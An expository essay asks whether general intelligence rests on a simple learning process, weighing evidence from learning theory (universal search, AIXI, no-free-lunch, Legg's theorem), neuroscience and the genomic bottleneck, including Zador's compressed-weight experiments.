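# Is There a Simple Learning Process Behind General Intelligence? The Evidence from Brains, Evolution and Machines

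## What a simple explanation of intelligence would say

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields. A person can use the same brain to pick up a second language, mend a bicycle and follow a geometry proof. That brain looks extremely complicated, and neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long disagreed about what that complexity means. Some think that a small process, repeated many times and supplied with experience, produces most of what a mature brain can do. Others think that evolution built intelligence out of many separate mechanisms and that it has no short explanation.

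In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* (2015), an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the physicist Michael Nielsen compared the problem of explaining intelligence with astronomy before Newton. A sixteenth-century observer saw planets, comets and stars move in quite different ways and had little reason to expect one rule for all of them. Newton's law of gravitation then explained these motions, and the tides as well. Intelligence might also have a simple explanation. Or it might depend on many unrelated mechanisms that evolved under different pressures, in which case nobody will ever find a simple algorithm for it. Nielsen counts a machine as intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking, so his question is whether a simple algorithm could think in roughly the same way as a human brain.

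Natural selection, another of his examples, fits the problem better than gravity does. It is a simple process that explains how kidneys came to exist, but not how they work. Similarly, a simple explanation of intelligence could briefly describe how a brain comes to know things, even if there is no brief way to describe everything it ends up knowing.

Nielsen leans towards believing that intelligence has a simple explanation, mainly, he admits, because optimists get more research done. Yet he doubts that anyone will ever find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that implements artificial intelligence. This forecast is hard to assess because he could mean a program that already contains the knowledge an intelligent being needs, or one that starts with almost none and acquires it.

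### Neurons, parameters and gradient descent

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. Some of these signals push it towards firing an electrical pulse and others hold it back, and it fires when the first kind outweigh the second by enough. Signals pass between neurons at junctions that the physiologist Charles Sherrington named synapses (Douglas and Martin, 2007, *The butterfly and the loom*). Synapses vary in strength, and experience can strengthen, weaken, create or remove them. Neuroscientists call these lasting changes plasticity. Nielsen gives round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections for the human brain, though direct counts of neurons are closer to 86 billion.

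The neocortex, or "cortex" for short, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. *Columnar connectome* describes it as roughly two millimetres thick in primates, with six layers. Its areas take part in perception, movement, planning and language. The subcortical regions beneath it include the thalamus, which passes most sensory signals up to the cortex; the basal ganglia, which help select actions; and the brainstem, which keeps the heart and lungs working. Some of the simplest theories of intelligence cover only the cortex and allow these older regions to be arbitrarily complex.

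Artificial neural networks use the same general idea. Simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number passing along it by another number, called a weight. The weights and any other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The usual way to set them is gradient descent, which measures the network's error, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce it, adjusts each one slightly in that direction and repeats.

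A network with one parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that it multiplies its input by w, that the input is 2 and that the right answer is 6. Let the error E be the square of the miss, (2w − 6)². Each step applies the same formula:

new w = w − η × dE/dw

Here dE/dw is the slope of the error, which is 4(2w − 6), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If w starts at 1 and η = 0.1, the slope is −16, so w rises to 2.6. The next slope is −3.2, so w rises to 2.92, then to 2.984. Further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large network adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once in the same way. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes by working backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it.

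### Four things that can each be simple or complex

This small example has four separate parts. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the connections in response to experience, here gradient descent. The architecture is the layout of units and possible connections before learning. The objective is the quantity that learning raises or lowers, here the error E. The learned content is what experience, rather than a designer, has stored in the connections, here the value 3. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* names the first three as the components that a designer specifies.

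The architecture limits which connections can exist, which makes some functions easy to learn and others hard. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) illustrates this with the convolutional networks used for images. A learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data is called its inductive bias. A very simple learning rule can depend heavily on an architecture that suits the task, so anyone who claims that intelligence is simple has to count the complexity of both the rule and the architecture.

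A learning process can be far simpler than what it produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is stored in millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but they cannot explain as simply how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far easier to understand than the connections that result.

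Their reason is that the world contains many facts that can't be derived from anything else. An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a well-known song has red ones. A brain has to store such facts more or less one by one, and Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of object. Games show more clearly what a few rules can and can't capture. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, although people have written instruction books on it for centuries.

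Mathematicians measure this kind of simplicity exactly with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. But an object can look irregular and still have a simple origin, as with the first million binary digits of pi, which look like coin tosses but can all be computed by a short program.

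Applied to a trained network, the measure gives a useful bound. Anyone who has the training code, the training data and the random numbers from which the weights started can run the training again and get the same weights. So, apart from a small constant:

complexity of the weights ≤ code + data + starting numbers

For a network that learned from a million photographs, the photographs take up nearly all of the right-hand side. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) instead learned from games it played against itself, so its data came from the rules of Go, which fit on a page. Given a short seed for the random numbers and a very large amount of computation, a short program could therefore regenerate its weights, which makes the network simple by Kolmogorov's measure. When Lillicrap and Kording treat skill at Go as hard to compress, they must mean something stricter, namely that no description is both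 short enough for a person to grasp and good enough to play from.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), however, argues that trained networks and brains ought to have some description shorter than a full list of their weights and activity values. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) offers partial support, citing a study in which 5% of a model's weights were enough to predict up to 95% of all its weights. That is a large reduction, but 5% of several million weights is still much longer than 100 lines of code.

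Another objection is to the division itself. In *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1986) called it a mistake to draw a clear line between what people learn and how they learn, because experience also changes how they learn. For example, a student who has learned to take notes learns the next subject differently. Genes may also supply some content directly, as they do for a newborn's reflexes. So the four parts do not divide neatly into innate and learned, where "innate" means arising from genes and development rather than from the individual's experience. Separating the parts is still useful, because a brain might have a simple learning rule and immensely complex learned content, and we can infer little about the rule from evidence about the content.

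### Four hypotheses

Four answers to Nielsen's question are specific enough to test.

- Hypothesis A: intelligence comes from a small process that runs over and over, by iteration or recursion.
- Hypothesis B: intelligence comes from initially random connections plus a learning rule.
- Hypothesis C: intelligence comes from one learning circuit, copied many times across the cortex.
- Hypothesis D: intelligence comes from many specialised mechanisms that evolution accumulated.

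Hypothesis A covers two related operations. Iteration repeatedly applies an operation to its own result. For example, repeated doubling from 1 gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, and only the latest number has to stay in memory. Recursion builds or processes a structure that contains smaller structures of the same kind. Minsky gives the phrase "the rat that the cat that the dog worried killed", in which one clause sits inside another. The listener has to remember the rat and the cat until the dog's clause is complete, and most people lose track. A machine that only iterates can also handle recursion if it can store the unfinished parts. The hypothesis therefore has to include a memory as well as a loop, and the size of that memory may matter as much as the operation.

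Alan Turing gave an early statement of Hypothesis B in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was first published in 1968. He described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected at random. In one version, each connection ran through a switch that outside signals could set to pass or block messages, so a trainer could turn a random network into a useful one. In a related design, the machine made tentative random choices, which a "pleasure" signal made permanent and a "pain" signal cancelled. Turing suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine of roughly this kind, but he thought that breathing, sneezing and other reflexes depend on circuits built for specific purposes.

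Hypothesis C comes from the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that receives touch, and found that the cells along one vertical track mostly responded to the same kind of stimulus at the same place on the body. He called such a vertical group a column, an idea whose history Haueis (2016) traces in *The life of the cortical column*. In 1978 he went much further. His reasoning, as *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* summarises it, was that columns have a similar anatomy everywhere in the neocortex, so every area must perform a similar function. On this view the visual cortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and the motor cortex moves the body because its output goes to the muscles. Neuroscientists still dispute both the idea of the column and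 the inference Mountcastle drew from it.

Minsky is the best-known proponent of hypothesis D. In his theory, a mind consists of many "agents", each about as complex as a small piece of a computer program and none of them intelligent. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) connects the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot had to look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. This took hundreds of small programs, and no single method of vision worked well by itself, because the robot could rarely make out a block's shape unless it also used knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. Minsky drew a general lesson about intelligence from such experience: "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought that researchers who looked for a unifying principle were copying particle physics in a field where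 its methods do not work.

The robot is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its programs were written by hand, and the networks that Lillicrap and Kording describe have since learned to recognise objects with one learning rule. Minsky's better argument is that the brain has hundreds of regions with different layouts, and that many of them serve different mental activities. Nielsen answers that these differences could arise from common principles, just as the paths of comets and planets both arise from gravity. Having many different regions therefore does not show that the brain works by many principles. But nobody has identified the common principles, and until somebody does, Minsky's reading of the anatomy could still be right.

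The two positions are also closer than they sound. Minsky allowed that an embryo might lay out the brain by repeating one building plan several times, but said genes must alter the plan at every step or the result would be uselessly repetitive. He also gave learning a large role. He thought genes cannot contain the idea of a person, but they can connect a brain region to detectors for voices, faces and human odours, and that region will then learn to recognise people. Mountcastle's followers and Minsky's could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much the alterations matter.

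Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, take a position between C and D. They propose that the brain optimises objectives, as artificial networks do, but that it has many of them, which differ between regions and change as the brain develops. The learning rule in such a brain could be short even if the list of objectives were long, and most of what evolution had to discover would be the objectives.

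A, B and C can all be true at once, since a copied circuit might start with random connections and work by repeating one step. D conflicts with each of them as an account of the whole brain, but D could be true below the cortex and C within it, which is close to what Turing believed. This overlap limits how well any one finding can distinguish between the hypotheses. For example, Nielsen's estimate that the genome holds far too little information to list the brain's connections fits A, B and C equally well, and it is also compatible with D, since thousands of genes could still each shape some region. Wiring that looks random in an adult could come from a random start or from a lifetime of learning. The table lists what the simplest form of each hypothesis predicts.

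| Hypothesis | Genomes | Anatomy | Wiring | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a small process, repeated | A few instructions are enough for the core process | Loops that return a circuit's output to its input, with a memory attached | Many feedback connections | A small program or network solves harder problems when it runs for more steps |
| B: random connections plus a learning rule | Genes set cell types, numbers and the rule, and leave single connections open | Little fine structure before experience | Close to random at first, ordered later by learning | Networks with random starting weights gain broad abilities from training |
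| C: one circuit, copied | One set of instructions serves the whole cortex, with small local changes | The same layers and cell types in every area | The same local circuit everywhere, with different long-range inputs and outputs | One learning module handles sight, sound and language |
| D: many specialised mechanisms | Thousands of genes, many of them with effects on particular regions | Many regions with different designs | Specific to each region, neither uniform nor random | No single method is enough, and general ability needs many different parts |

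## What mathematics allows: general learners, short programs and their limits

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a short program, called universal search, that can solve an enormous range of problems. It works on any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are correct.

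### Trying every program

Every program is ultimately a string of 0s and 1s, so a machine can list all possible programs without knowing what any of them does. Universal search runs the whole list. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the procedure, which comes down to this:

1. Run all programs in parallel, and give a program that is L bits long a fraction 2^−L of the computing time.
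2. Whenever a program outputs an answer, check it.
3. Stop at the first answer that passes.

A 10-bit program therefore gets about a thousandth of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half of that. A simpler variant runs the first program on the list at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

The cost follows from the time shares. If a program of length L solves the problem, it has to wait about 2^L times as long as it would with the machine to itself:

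total time ≤ 2^L × (running time of that program + time to check its answer)

For a 100-bit solution, 2^L is about 1.3 × 10^30. If that solution runs in only a thousand steps, universal search could take 1.3 × 10^33 steps, or about 40 million years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. Yet 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. The hundred lines of code that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind for an object-recognising network would be far longer. Even if someone could compress them to 1,000 bits, 2^L would be about 10^301.

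Computer scientists still call the method optimal, because the factor depends only on the length of the solution program and stays the same however large the problem gets. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the factor could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially. Hutter reduced the factor another way, with an algorithm that also searches for proofs that a program solves the problem. His algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves it, plus a fixed delay. But the bound on that delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the enormous slowdown remains. The algorithm also needs a formal statement of the problem, and nobody can write one for a task like judging whether a friend is upset.

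Generality alone, then, does not require a complicated mechanism. If the brain has to be complicated, it must be for another reason, and speed is the obvious candidate.

Ray Solomonoff had already applied a preference for short programs to prediction in 1964. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, and predicts by a weighted vote. After 010101, the program that alternates forever easily outweighs longer ones that alternate six times and then do something else. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes the predictor as ξ = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν, where ν runs over roughly every way of assigning probabilities that a program can approximate, K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and 2^−K(ν) is its starting weight. No computer can carry this out exactly, because it would have to know which programs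 will never produce another symbol, and Turing proved that no program can decide such questions in general. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same scheme to choose the actions that maximise expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler environments count exponentially more. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. AIXI is also impossible to compute, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a formal definition rather than an algorithm.

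Even these ideal learners depend on a programming language chosen in advance, which determines the lengths of programs and their weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen.

### No free lunch

Could a learner avoid such choices and simply follow the data? Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that it could not. The simplest version of his no-free-lunch theorem concerns a finite set of possible inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of some inputs but not all, and its error is the share of wrong guesses on the inputs it has not seen. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, then:

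expected error = 1/2, for every learning algorithm

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone tastes six kinds and has to guess whether each of the other two is tasty. Those two can be tasty or not in four combinations. Any pair of guesses is entirely right for one combination, half right for two and entirely wrong for one, so the average error is a half. However cleverly the taster uses the first six bowls, this average stays the same, because all four combinations fit those bowls equally well.

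Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and picking the algorithm that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, by these theorems, picking the algorithm that predicts it worst does equally well on average over all possible problems. The exact equality holds when a guess is scored only as right or wrong, but Wolpert noted in 1995 that it can fail when the penalty is the square of the error.

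In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute a common reading of the theorem, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. That reading would favour hypothesis D, the view that intelligence consists of many specialised mechanisms. They argue that the problems people care about look nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. Nearly all random data are incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length have a description at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data compress well, and a single learner that prefers simple explanations could exploit this in many fields.

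They tested the idea on networks designed for photographs. They took tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no particular relation to each other, so the assumptions built into an image network should be useless or harmful. The networks still predicted the labels well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this success, which suggests that much of it came from a general preference for simple functions. This simplicity bias also appears in language models, and biologists have looked for it in evolution.

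Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a collection of specialised learners can become one general learner. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network that does better on small collections of pictures, with a larger network that does better on big ones. With a penalty for relying on the larger network, the combination did well on both. In principle the same method works on a much larger scale. They calculate that 20,000 held-back examples are enough to choose among 100 million candidate models and, with 99% probability, estimate the chosen model's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points. But all 100 million models would have to be trained first, so this general learner, like universal search, is easy to specify but would take an enormous amount of computation to run.

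Wolpert does not accept that arguments of this kind refute his theorem. In his view, replies based on Kolmogorov complexity assume that short descriptions are more likely, so it is unsurprising that algorithms sharing this assumption do better. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely in practice. He argues that a learner does well only if its assumptions match the world, which requires the world to be non-random in the particular way the learner expects. Goldblum and colleagues agree with the mathematics, and their experiments make a good case that this match exists for the data they tried.

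It is less certain how far the finding extends. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the simplicity comes from the way people collect and organise data, rather than from the world. Somebody chose the columns in the table of airline delays, presumably because they seemed relevant. A brain's data is also selected, because eyes and ears respond to only a small part of what is going on around them. Some of the assumptions that make learning easy could therefore be built into the sense organs instead of the cortex.

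Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners that take in only data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model that limits or ranks the possible explanations, and the same algorithm can work with many different models. In a brain, the learning rule could likewise be short and general while the architecture contained most of the assumptions. The theorem implies that there must be assumptions somewhere in the system, but it sets no lower limit on the complexity of the learning rule.

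### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result that looks much worse for simple theories of intelligence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. He proved that there is a constant c such that, for every n:

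if a computable predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c

So a computable predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from the theorem only because no program can compute it.

For any given predictor, the proof builds an endless sequence of bits on which every guess is wrong. Each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, and the predictor sees that bit before guessing the next. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat is defeated by the alternating sequence 101010 and so on. Random guessing does not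 solve the problem, because a program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one down.

Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, by constructing a predictor with a complexity only slightly above n bits that learns every sequence up to that level. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts with the first one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs get stuck and never produce another symbol, so the predictor needs a way to tell when to stop waiting for them. Legg therefore built in the number of programs that never stop producing symbols, which takes about n bits to write down. This number accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity, and it has little to do with any regularity an animal would need to learn.

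Another of Legg's results makes the theorem a much weaker objection to a simple theory of the brain. He described one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit within 2^n steps once n is large enough. These include any sequence a physical process could plausibly compute, and the predictor's length stays the same however complex the sequence is. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore impossible to compute in practice. Brains need to learn the regularities of our world, such as how objects fall and what other people are likely to do, rather than these sequences.

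But the short predictor is very slow. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. At n = 50, a single guess takes about 5 × 10^30 steps.

A learner that is both short and fast must still have blind spots among patterns that are short and fast to produce. A program can defeat a fast predictor by computing each of its guesses and outputting the opposite bit, which takes little longer than making the guess. Legg notes that his theorem carries over to measures of complexity that count computing time. Whether this matters depends on how often such patterns occur. Falling stones do not adapt to an observer's expectations, but an opponent in a guessing game might, if they could model the other player well enough to predict each move.

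### The assumptions a brain needs

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, apply the no free lunch theorem to brains. The more a learner assumes, the less data it needs, but the fewer problems it can solve. People learn quickly in many fields, so their brains must contain assumptions specific enough to make learning fast and broad enough to apply widely. George and colleagues call these assumptions the "Goldilocks" set and regard the brain as proof that it exists. On their account, human intelligence is general only within limits, and evolution found the assumptions that suit the world people live in.

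George and colleagues give an example from vision. Most objects have fairly smooth surfaces that end at sharp edges. In the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, some cells respond mainly to patches of surface and others mainly to edges. George and colleagues suggest that this division builds in the assumption that shape and surface vary separately. That would explain why people recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one. It might also explain why people find QR codes so hard to remember, while an artificial network can learn to classify them.

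The example is plausible, but it does not show that the assumption is innate. People rarely practise telling QR codes apart, whereas the network trains on them. George and colleagues also mention that children recognise line drawings without being taught, but those children have already spent a long time looking at real edges. George and colleagues call the bias innate, although they say only that evolution may have discovered it.

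Their general argument is stronger than this example. Learning from experience already requires some assumptions, so experience cannot have supplied the first ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related result, that a predictor can outperform an idealised version of Solomonoff's only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. Evolution is a natural source of such information for an animal, because ancestors whose brains made useless assumptions left fewer descendants. But Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem for search as well as for learning, and it covers computer methods modelled on natural selection. Selection could find good assumptions only because fitness in the real world has some structure that selection can follow.

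None of this settles how many assumptions there are. Evolution might have supplied a general preference for simple and smooth explanations that serves the whole cortex, as hypothesis C would suggest, or hundreds of separate assumptions about faces, food, falling and speech, which is closer to Minsky's view. For machines, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) favours a small number of assumptions. It proposes building a general-purpose learner from a very flexible set of possible explanations and a bias towards simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues cite an image network close to the state of the art that takes only 280 characters of code. That count leaves out the large software library on which the code relies. Engineers needed decades of trial and error to find the design, but a good design can be very short even if it is very hard to find.

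Universal search is simple and general, but far too slow to be practical. Brains learn within a lifetime, on about 20 watts of power. Whether a learner that efficient can also be simple is an open question, and no known theorem rules it out.

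## How much of the brain the genome can specify

Any assumptions that evolution has built into the brain must reach a newborn mainly through its genome, the full DNA sequence it inherits. DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, so specifying each one takes two bits. Nobody can yet determine a brain's wiring from this sequence, but we can easily compare the number of bits in the genome with the number needed to list the brain's connections.

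### Counting the bits

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called the mismatch between the two numbers the "genomic bottleneck". He assumes 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 synapses. To record where one synapse leads, the list has to pick out one neuron among 10^11, and this takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. So:

genome: 3 × 10^9 nucleotides × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

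list of connections: 10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which slightly overstates it. Even if one bit were enough for each synapse, the list would still be about 17,000 times longer than the genome. The list also leaves out the strength of each synapse, but Zador thinks this would add only a few bits per synapse, since synapses are probably too noisy for precise strengths to matter.

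The genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has enough room to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying the target neuron of each synapse takes 9 bits, so a complete list would take about 63,000 bits. That is only 0.03% of the worm's genome, which has about 10^8 nucleotides, or 2 × 10^8 bits. The wiring is also largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genes fixed each connection. But the genome need not contain such a list. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that inferred general wiring rules for some of the worm's connections from the genes active in each neuron, so even this small nervous system may develop by rules.

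The human genome is only about 30 times longer than that of the worm C. elegans, yet it has to produce a brain with some 300 million times as many neurons. Some animals have far more DNA than people do, including the marbled lungfish, which has over 40 times as much. Zador takes this as a hint that our smaller genome could be an advantage, because it forces evolution to find wiring rules that work generally. This is weak evidence, because even a genome the size of the lungfish's would be about 15,000 times too small to specify every connection in the human brain, so humans would need such rules anyway.

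### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen tries to estimate how much of this information is specific to human brains. He starts from a count of roughly 125 million base pairs at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ. (A base pair is a nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand.) At two bits each, the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument. The resulting 125 million bits correspond to about 25 million words of English, or 30 times the King James Bible. He estimates that describing all the brain's connections would take 70 quadrillion bits, about half a billion times as many.

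This ratio is much larger than Zador's, partly because Nielsen allows about 700 bits per connection instead of 37. He also compares all the connections in a human brain with only the genetic difference from a chimpanzee, although building a human brain takes the shared DNA as well. If we use the whole genome, his figures give a ratio of about 12 million. Nielsen accepts that the key to intelligence might lie in the shared DNA, but he guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the part that differs.

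Nielsen's count of 125 million differing base pairs is out of date. It came from genomes with gaps, because earlier methods could not sequence long stretches of repeated DNA. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled nearly all the gaps for the chimpanzee and five other apes. When repeated and hard-to-align regions are included, humans and chimpanzees differ in around 15% of their DNA, compared with the 4% implied by Nielsen's count. His method would then give about 450 million differing base pairs and 450 million bits for the brain, 3.6 times his original estimate.

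This does not mean that the human brain needed 3.6 times as much new information, because most of the difference lies outside protein-coding sequences and a lot of it is repetitive. On human chromosome 2, *Incomplete lineage sorting of segmental duplications* found that repeats make up most of the sequence that fails to align with other primates. Describing a sequence that occurs a thousand times takes little more space than describing it once and giving the number of copies. Two chimpanzees can also differ by up to 9% by the broader measure, even though both have chimpanzee brains. Some repeated regions matter because they contain human-specific genes that affect the growth of the cortex, but the number of differing letters is a poor measure of what changed in the brain.

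### Rules in place of a list

If the genome cannot list the brain's connections, it must contain rules for making them. A short rule can produce a large and precise structure, so these rules may build more than a rough network for learning to complete. Zador's simplest example is a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which fixes every connection in a grid of any size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes richer rules from real development. For instance, growing nerve fibres can find their targets by recognising molecules on the surfaces of other cells, and one module can recur many times without new instructions for each copy.

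The bottleneck does rule out some kinds of innate wiring. The bound on the complexity of a trained network's weights has a rough counterpart for a newborn brain:

complexity of the wiring ≤ genome + rest of the egg + surroundings before birth + chance events

The random motion of molecules during brain development could easily supply 10^15 bits. But its effects differ from one spider to the next, so they cannot explain why all the spiders of a species build the same kind of web. The parts of the wiring that reliably produce an innate skill must have a much shorter description.

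Zador argues that evolution fitted a great deal of behaviour into the genome, and that most of what animals do comes from their genes rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt from the start. Mice react defensively to a looming shape, which might be a bird of prey, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. Many AI researchers suspect that young animals have a powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that this is possible, but a newborn colt has had hardly any experience to learn from.

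His best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A skill that appears early in life may be inherited or quickly learned, but the fostering rules out the mother's example as the source of the difference between species.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate skills. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when it raises the final level or when the environment changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn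 where the local groves are.

Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at a particular spot. Young rats have these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, but the rats form a new map in each new environment. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them, but have to learn to recognise individual ones. This division between the innate and the learned is close to the one Minsky suggested.

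These cases are strong evidence that specialised behaviour can pass through the bottleneck, as hypothesis D requires. The claim about *most* behaviour is less secure, because Zador gives examples rather than a count. Innate skill also doesn't require genes to fix the wiring directly. Neurons fire spontaneously before birth, and a simple plasticity rule could use this activity to organise a circuit. Shuvaev and colleagues note that such use-dependent rules can produce orientation columns, groups of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at the same angle.

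Burrowing is also very different from general intelligence. Zador calls humans an outlier because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He suggests that the bottleneck favoured generic rules for wiring and plasticity, and notes that the visual and auditory cortex are wired similarly. His view of the cortex is therefore fairly close to hypothesis C, although his view of behaviour as a whole is closer to D.

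### An artificial genomic bottleneck

Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues tested whether a small set of numbers can give an artificial network useful abilities before any training. They used a large network, which stands for the brain, to do the task, and a small one, which stands for the genome, to generate the large network's weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights. It has far fewer parameters than there are weights, so it can't store each weight separately and has to capture patterns in them.

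The two networks develop together:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that the small network generates.
4. Train the large network briefly from this new starting point, and return to step 2.

Shuvaev and colleagues then tested the large network with freshly generated weights and no further training. They first used a standard set of handwritten digits, on which guessing is right 10% of the time. The large network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy after ordinary training. With weights generated by a small network of 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, it scored 94%. With weights generated by a network of 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, it scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy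 to chance, so performance depended on how the weights were arranged as well as on their overall mix of values.

Colour photographs in ten categories were harder to classify. With 92-fold compression, the generated network reached 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. The method also worked on networks that learn from reward. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network kept nearly all its skill at compressions of up to about 3,500-fold.

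The effect on later learning was less impressive. On the photographs, a network with generated weights started at a higher level than one with random weights, but then improved along the same curve rather than learning faster. Zador had argued in an earlier essay that innate structure lets animals learn very rapidly, and this result does not support that idea when the task stays the same.

The results were mixed when the task changed. Networks that started with weights generated for digits learned pictures of clothing more slowly than networks that started with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images, so they tried moving from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. The generated weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. This matched the result of copying all the original weights,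 but with 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. The early layers seem to have learned features common to many images, and compression seems to have kept these features.

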